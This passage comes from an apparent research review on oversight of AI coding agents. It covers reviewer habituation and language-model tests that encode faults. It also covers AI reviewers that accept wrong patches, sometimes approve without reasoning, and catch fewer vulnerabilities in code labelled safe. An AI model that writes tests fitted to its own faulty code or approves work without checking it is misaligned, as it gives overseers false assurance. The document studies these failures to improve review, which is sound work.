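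Duma and colleagues found a similar change in what comments were for. About 26 per cent of human comments on agent-written pull requests instructed an AI system, for example to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6 per cent on human-written ones. A reviewer who gives such instructions is partly doing an author's job, and may become attached to the result as authors do.

### Do reviewers relax with practice?

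Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Their approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over that period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

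Meanwhile, comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits reviewers who approve by reflex better than reviewers who have learned from experience which changes to trust. The fall in comments is weak support for this, because reviewers have less to say about changes they approve. As an extreme case, suppose that approvals never included comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 comments. The rise in approvals would then lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, even if reviewers read every change as carefully as before.

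A follow-up using the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* by Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), found no steady decline in how varied, technical or actionable the comments were, and their average length hardly changed. But their content did change. The researchers used a language model to represent comments as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and measured the distance between each reviewer's earlier and later comments. The average distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each reviewer's comments at random. Reviewers changed in different directions, so this doesn't show that they became less careful. They may have been commenting on different kinds of code changes.

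The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. If the code did improve, reviewers were right to approve more of it, provided they judged the agents by how earlier changes had turned out rather than by their own past approvals.

These results are compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found, although the two groups seem to disagree about whether oversight is weakening. Human reviewers may now be seeing more of the agents' changes, while each reviewer becomes more willing to approve them.

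### Reassurance before the check begins

A reviewer has often seen tidy code, a clear description and passing tests before she checks an agent's change, and each can make her more confident that it is correct.

Neat code is persuasive because human programmers who take care over names and layout may well take care over logic too. A language model can write neat code even when its logic is wrong, so neatness is much weaker evidence that its code is correct. Of the 158 respondents who told Rahman and colleagues why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 46 mentioned code that looked right but wasn't. Reviewers who know about this problem in general may still fail to discount the neatness of the code in front of them.

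An AI agent's description of its change influences which hypothesis the reviewer tests. If the agent writes that its leap-year function "returns yes for years divisible by 4 but not by 100", the reviewer may check only that the code does this, and miss that both the code and the description wrongly exclude 2000, which was a leap year. A tester working from a faulty specification can miss mistakes in the same way. To avoid this, the reviewer could write down what the change should do before reading the description.

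A good description also helps a change get reviewed at all. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 64.9 per cent of respondents said a vague or generic AI-written description would make them postpone or skip a review. Putting off these reviews or skipping them is a reasonable way to save time, but it rewards agents for writing good descriptions, which is easier than writing correct code.

Passing tests are better evidence than either, since faulty code at least has a chance of failing them. But a reviewer can easily count them twice. In the same survey, 66.5 per cent said they wanted AI-written changes to pass automated checks before they began a review. Suppose one such reviewer is 90 per cent sure of an agent's changes because nine in ten of those she reviewed in the past turned out to be right. All of those changes had also passed their tests, so 90 per cent is already her estimate for a change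 that passes, and she shouldn't raise it when she sees that the latest one has passed.

Together, the three signals can greatly increase a reviewer's confidence in the code. If the reviewer thinks each signal is twice as likely to accompany correct code as faulty code, and treats the signals as independent, then all three multiply the reviewer's estimated odds that the code is correct by eight.

| Belief at the start | After one signal | After two | After three |
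|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 85.7% | 92.3% | 96.0% |

The second row could be a reviewer who trusts agents less, as most respondents said they did. After three reassuring signals, she is surer of the code than the more trusting reviewer was at the start, without having read any of it. If the agent's faulty changes come with all three signals as often as its correct ones do, she should still be only 75 per cent sure. The signals are also unlikely to be independent when the same agent wrote the code and the description, since one misunderstanding can affect both.

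This arithmetic doesn't measure reviewers' behavior, and there is little evidence on how passing tests affect it. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found a link between automated check results and participation in reviews, and suggests that passing checks may give reviewers more confidence. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) describes an analysis of 685 GitHub projects in which continuous integration was associated with about one fewer review comment per pull request. Reviewers may have relaxed because the tests passed, or the tests may have caught problems that reviewers would otherwise have pointed out.

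There appears to be no published experiment in which only some reviewers are told that a change has passed its tests. In the security-patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, everyone knew that the patches had passed. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) cites an experiment on test-driven code review, in which reviewers look at the tests before the code. Looking at the tests first had no significant effect on the number or quality of comments, but the experiment did not examine the effect of knowing that the tests had passed.

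The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could seed a change with a fault that its tests don't catch, tell a random half of the reviewers that the tests passed, and ask all of them how confident they are in the change before and after reading it. The important comparison would be how many reviewers in each group found the fault. Higher confidence wouldn't by itself show bias, because passing tests are a good reason to be more confident.

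## When AI systems write the tests or do the review

Coding agents often submit tests with their changes, and some teams have a second AI system review each change. These systems could supply the tests that people tend to leave out if they try hard to make the code fail. But when they infer the correct behavior from the code itself, their passing tests and approvals are only weak evidence that the code is correct.

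### The test oracle problem

Test inputs are easy to produce, but the expected output has to come from a source that reflects what the program should do. Software researchers call such a source an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem.

Suppose a shop delivers orders of £50 or more free and charges £5 to deliver smaller ones. A coding agent writes this function:

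```
def delivery_charge(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be "greater than or equal to", so the function wrongly charges £5 on an order of exactly £50. Someone asks a language model to write tests, giving it the code but not the shop's rule.

1. The model reads the code, in which the charge changes at 50.
2. It chooses 50 as an input, which is sensible because faults often occur at boundaries.
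3. It works out that the code returns 5 for this input.
4. It writes a test that expects 5.
5. The test passes.

The test passes because of the fault. If somebody later corrects the function, the test will fail, and a programmer who trusts it may put the fault back.

A model that receives only the shop's rule has no code to copy. It may choose the same input, but it will expect 0, so its test will fail and expose the fault. Researchers say both tests trigger the fault, because the function gives a wrong answer for their input, but only the second test detects it.

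Several of the developers recorded by Aniche and colleagues also made this mistake. A language model can make it even without a stake in the code, because the code is the most detailed account of the program's behaviour in its prompt.

### Tools that discarded failing tests

Some early tools kept only the tests that the existing code passed. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) describes one that discards any generated test that fails on its first run, because it can't tell whether the test has found a bug or expects the wrong answer. The remaining tests are useful for regression testing, which means checking that later changes don't alter what the code does now. But they can't show that the code is already wrong, because it has passed all of them.

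*Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) tested three tools on 287 faulty programs written by students. Two of the tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, kept only passing tests. Of CoverAgent's 287 final test sets, 171 passed on the faulty program and failed on a correct one, as did 62 of the 91 sets that CoverUp produced. CoverAgent had discarded 470 tests that would have exposed a fault, and CoverUp had discarded 400. GitHub Copilot, which didn't filter its tests, produced only 12 sets that passed on the faulty program and failed on a correct one, and 194 that exposed the fault.

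The researchers also tried CoverAgent and CoverUp on an old version of SymPy, a mathematics library whose Morse code for the digit 1 was wrong for more than three years. Both tools discarded the tests that involved encoding a 1.

Besides filtering, seeing faulty code can lead models to miss bugs. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model rejected a correct test on the grounds that the method "is expected to return -2", which was what the faulty code returned. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared tests that 11 models wrote after seeing correct or incorrect code. On 41 examples from real projects, the tests detected 13.5 per cent of bugs when the model had seen correct code and 7.1 per cent when it had seen incorrect code.

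*Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed 20 methods that use language models to produce expected answers, and 75 per cent of them still included the program under test in the prompt.

### Writing tests after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied what happens when a model writes code and then tests it, as coding agents often do. They had five language models solve short programming tasks, kept only the solutions that gave wrong answers, removed the most obvious faults, and used the hardest one left for each task. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description.

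Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 per cent of the faults, compared with about 14 per cent for tests written after the code. All five models did worse when they wrote the tests after the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. In a separate comparison, giving a model the description as well as the code improved detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, did not close the gap.

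The tests written from the description didn't run noticeably more of the code, and they often triggered fewer faults. Some of the less successful methods also produced more tests. The tests from the description therefore probably did better because their expected answers were better, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check those answers directly. On one set of tasks, even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing the model the code.

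But the better method still missed three out of four faults. The faulty solutions were written by models using the same descriptions, and a model that misreads "£50 or more" when it writes the code may misread it again when it writes the tests, even if the code is hidden. The study also doesn't report how often tests written from the description rejected correct code, which a team would need to know before adopting the method. All five models were small or fairly old, so stronger models may do better.

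In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) used harder faults, again in code written by language models. They chose sets of generated tests that ran as much of the code as possible or caught as many artificial faults as possible. On average, these sets triggered 32 to 39 per cent of the 6,066 faults but detected only 1 to 2 per cent. The models had written many of the right inputs but had given the wrong expected answers for them.

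For tests that triggered a fault, the researchers then hid the code and had the models write new expected answers from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. If all the new answers had been right, detection would have risen to the triggering rate, about a third, so hiding the code solved only a small part of the problem. The gain is also hard to interpret because it appeared only in the sets chosen for catching artificial faults, although the other sets received new answers too. The researchers also identified the triggering tests by comparing each faulty program with a correct one, which a team testing new code doesn't have.

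### Wrong tests in real projects

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) used 145 pull requests from three large Python projects instead of short exercises. They made small artificial changes to the code and kept the faults that each project's own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, revising it up to six times to make it pass. The researchers also kept tests that still failed at the end, which an ordinary test-generation tool would discard.

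| What the generated test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only if the fault is present | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails only if the fault is present | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes either way | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails either way | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row endorse the fault and those in the second expose it. An ordinary tool would keep only the tests that passed on the faulty code, those in the first and third rows. Of these, 11 to 29 per cent endorsed the fault, depending on the project.

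In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. A person who had tried the function would probably have suspected a bug.

The difference between the first two rows comes partly from the method, because telling a model to revise a test until it passes removes tests that expose faults. The faults were also artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. The result still matters because many tools revise tests until they pass.

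Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-endorsing tests through later versions of the projects, and 83 to 91 per cent still endorsed the fault at the end. This is not very surprising, because nobody corrected the faults in the simulation, and a test that expects a wrong answer keeps expecting it until somebody changes the test or the code. The projects' own tests rarely caught these faults later, which is more worrying. A developer's test failed at some point on 36 per cent of the faults in SciPy, but on only 6 per cent in Qiskit and 8 per cent in pandas.

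### Using models to find faults

Generated tests can still help find bugs if the tool keeps the tests that fail. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) presents TestAgent, which treats a failing test as a possible sign of a bug instead of always repairing the test. Two of its authors examined 167 suspected bugs from six projects and confirmed 154. About 70 per cent of the confirmed bugs involved poor handling of invalid or exceptional input, the same area where negative tests had proved productive at Infosys. The authors were judging their own tool, and the figures don't show how many bugs it missed.

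Generated tests sometimes do better than human-written ones and sometimes worse. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared the two, partly on 29 real bugs from Python projects, and describes when each kind does best. But comparisons on real bugs can be unfair to a project's own tests, because a bug that gets into a project has usually passed them.

Some tests don't need an exact expected answer. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) explains that an oracle can also check a general property, compare several runs of the program or rely on a person's judgment. For the leap-year function, a tester could run 400 consecutive years and check that exactly 97 are leap years. Code that checks only for divisibility by 4 will find 100, and code that excludes every century year will find 96. Both versions fail the test, and the tester doesn't have to work out the answer for any particular year.

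The property has to come from the calendar, because a model that takes it from the code can copy the fault again. It also has to be a property that the faulty code violates. "A larger order never costs more to deliver" is true of the shop's rule, but the faulty delivery function satisfies it too.

Another approach is to compare versions of a program. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed TrickCatcher, which looks for bugs in programs that already pass their tests. It first has a language model write variants of the program, using both the program and its specification. If two versions of the delivery function return different results for an order of £50, a tester knows to check that input, though she still has to decide which version is right.

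In 2025, Salman and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT shows confirmation bias when it designs tests, then designed a system of several AI agents to reduce the bias. They present the system as a vision and report no trial, so there is no evidence yet that it would lead testers to write inconsistent tests more often or find more faults.

When language models generate tests, they often find inputs that trigger a fault but write the wrong expected answer, so such a system might work best if the model listed cases that the specification leaves out, such as an order of £0 or a negative total after a refund, and a person decided what should happen. This would also help people like the students at Oulu, who ran out of ideas. A fair trial would give the suggestions to a random half of the testers and count the faults that each half found. The number of inconsistent tests would be a poor measure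 because it would rise even if testers copied the suggestions without thinking.

### AI reviewers and plausible patches

An AI reviewer can read a change, run it and write tests for it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three AI reviewers 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests in a standard benchmark. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

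The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5 and two cheaper models from the same family, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The table shows how many of the 55 wrong patches each accepted and the average cost of a review.

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
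| Opus 5.5 | 37 (4.4 cents) | 26 (9.5 cents) | 25 (12.0 cents) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (2.3 cents) | 33 (2.7 cents) | 27 (4.7 cents) |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (0.2 cents) | 35 (0.4 cents) | 28 (0.8 cents) |

More effort helped every model, but even the best combination of model and effort accepted 45 per cent of the wrong patches. The reviewers were much better at recognising correct patches, and none rejected more than seven of the 35. If one patch in six is wrong before review, approval by Opus at medium effort raises the chance that a patch is correct from 83.3 to 90.9 per cent. That improvement is worth ten cents, although one in eleven approved patches would still be wrong.

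When the models rejected a patch, they had usually tried to break it. Of 232 rejections, 216 included a specific input and its result, or a command the reviewer had run. Approvals were sometimes much less thorough. Whenever a model gave its verdict without first producing any reasoning, it approved the patch. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches this way, and six of them were wrong.

A different model may be a better second reviewer than the same model at higher effort. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches. According to the paper's counts, a second review by Opus at high effort would have caught two more, while one by Haiku at high effort would have caught five more for less than a tenth of the price. The gap is only three patches, and Haiku also rejected slightly more of the correct ones, so the result justifies a larger trial but not yet a change of reviewer.

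The two models also tended to make the same mistakes. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have accepted about 13 (26 × 28 / 55), but both accepted 21. A team that treats two approvals as independent evidence will therefore be overconfident, just as it would be if it counted several similar tests as separate evidence.

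Some of these shared "mistakes" may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the strict test checks. Without those patches, the study no longer shows a reliable benefit from high effort for any model. In 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches, the reviewer described the defect, so a team that reads only the verdict would miss that description.

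Two of the three researchers have an interest in the subject, as Shen develops Trust My Bot, which uses an AI reviewer to check code, and Zhang belongs to the same project. The researchers also used Claude models, including models under test, to judge what the bug reports required and to classify the reasons for each verdict, and no person checked those classifications. They registered their plan for Opus before the main reviews began but changed 11 of the 90 labels afterwards. Their main conclusions were the same under the original labels.

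### Expectations in AI reviewers

An AI reviewer's verdict can depend on what it is told about the code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models it tested detected fewer vulnerabilities in code described as safe.

A model's training may have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official Django fixes from the bug reports alone, and it reproduced many of them almost completely, presumably because it had seen them in training. When it reviewed patches at medium effort, it accepted 64 per cent of the wrong patches for bugs whose fixes it had fully reproduced, compared with 27 per cent for the other bugs. The comparison included only 54 patches. Opus may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, without checking the differences, or those bugs may have been harder to review. Testing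 the same reviewer on new private code, where it has no fix to remember, would help separate the two explanations.
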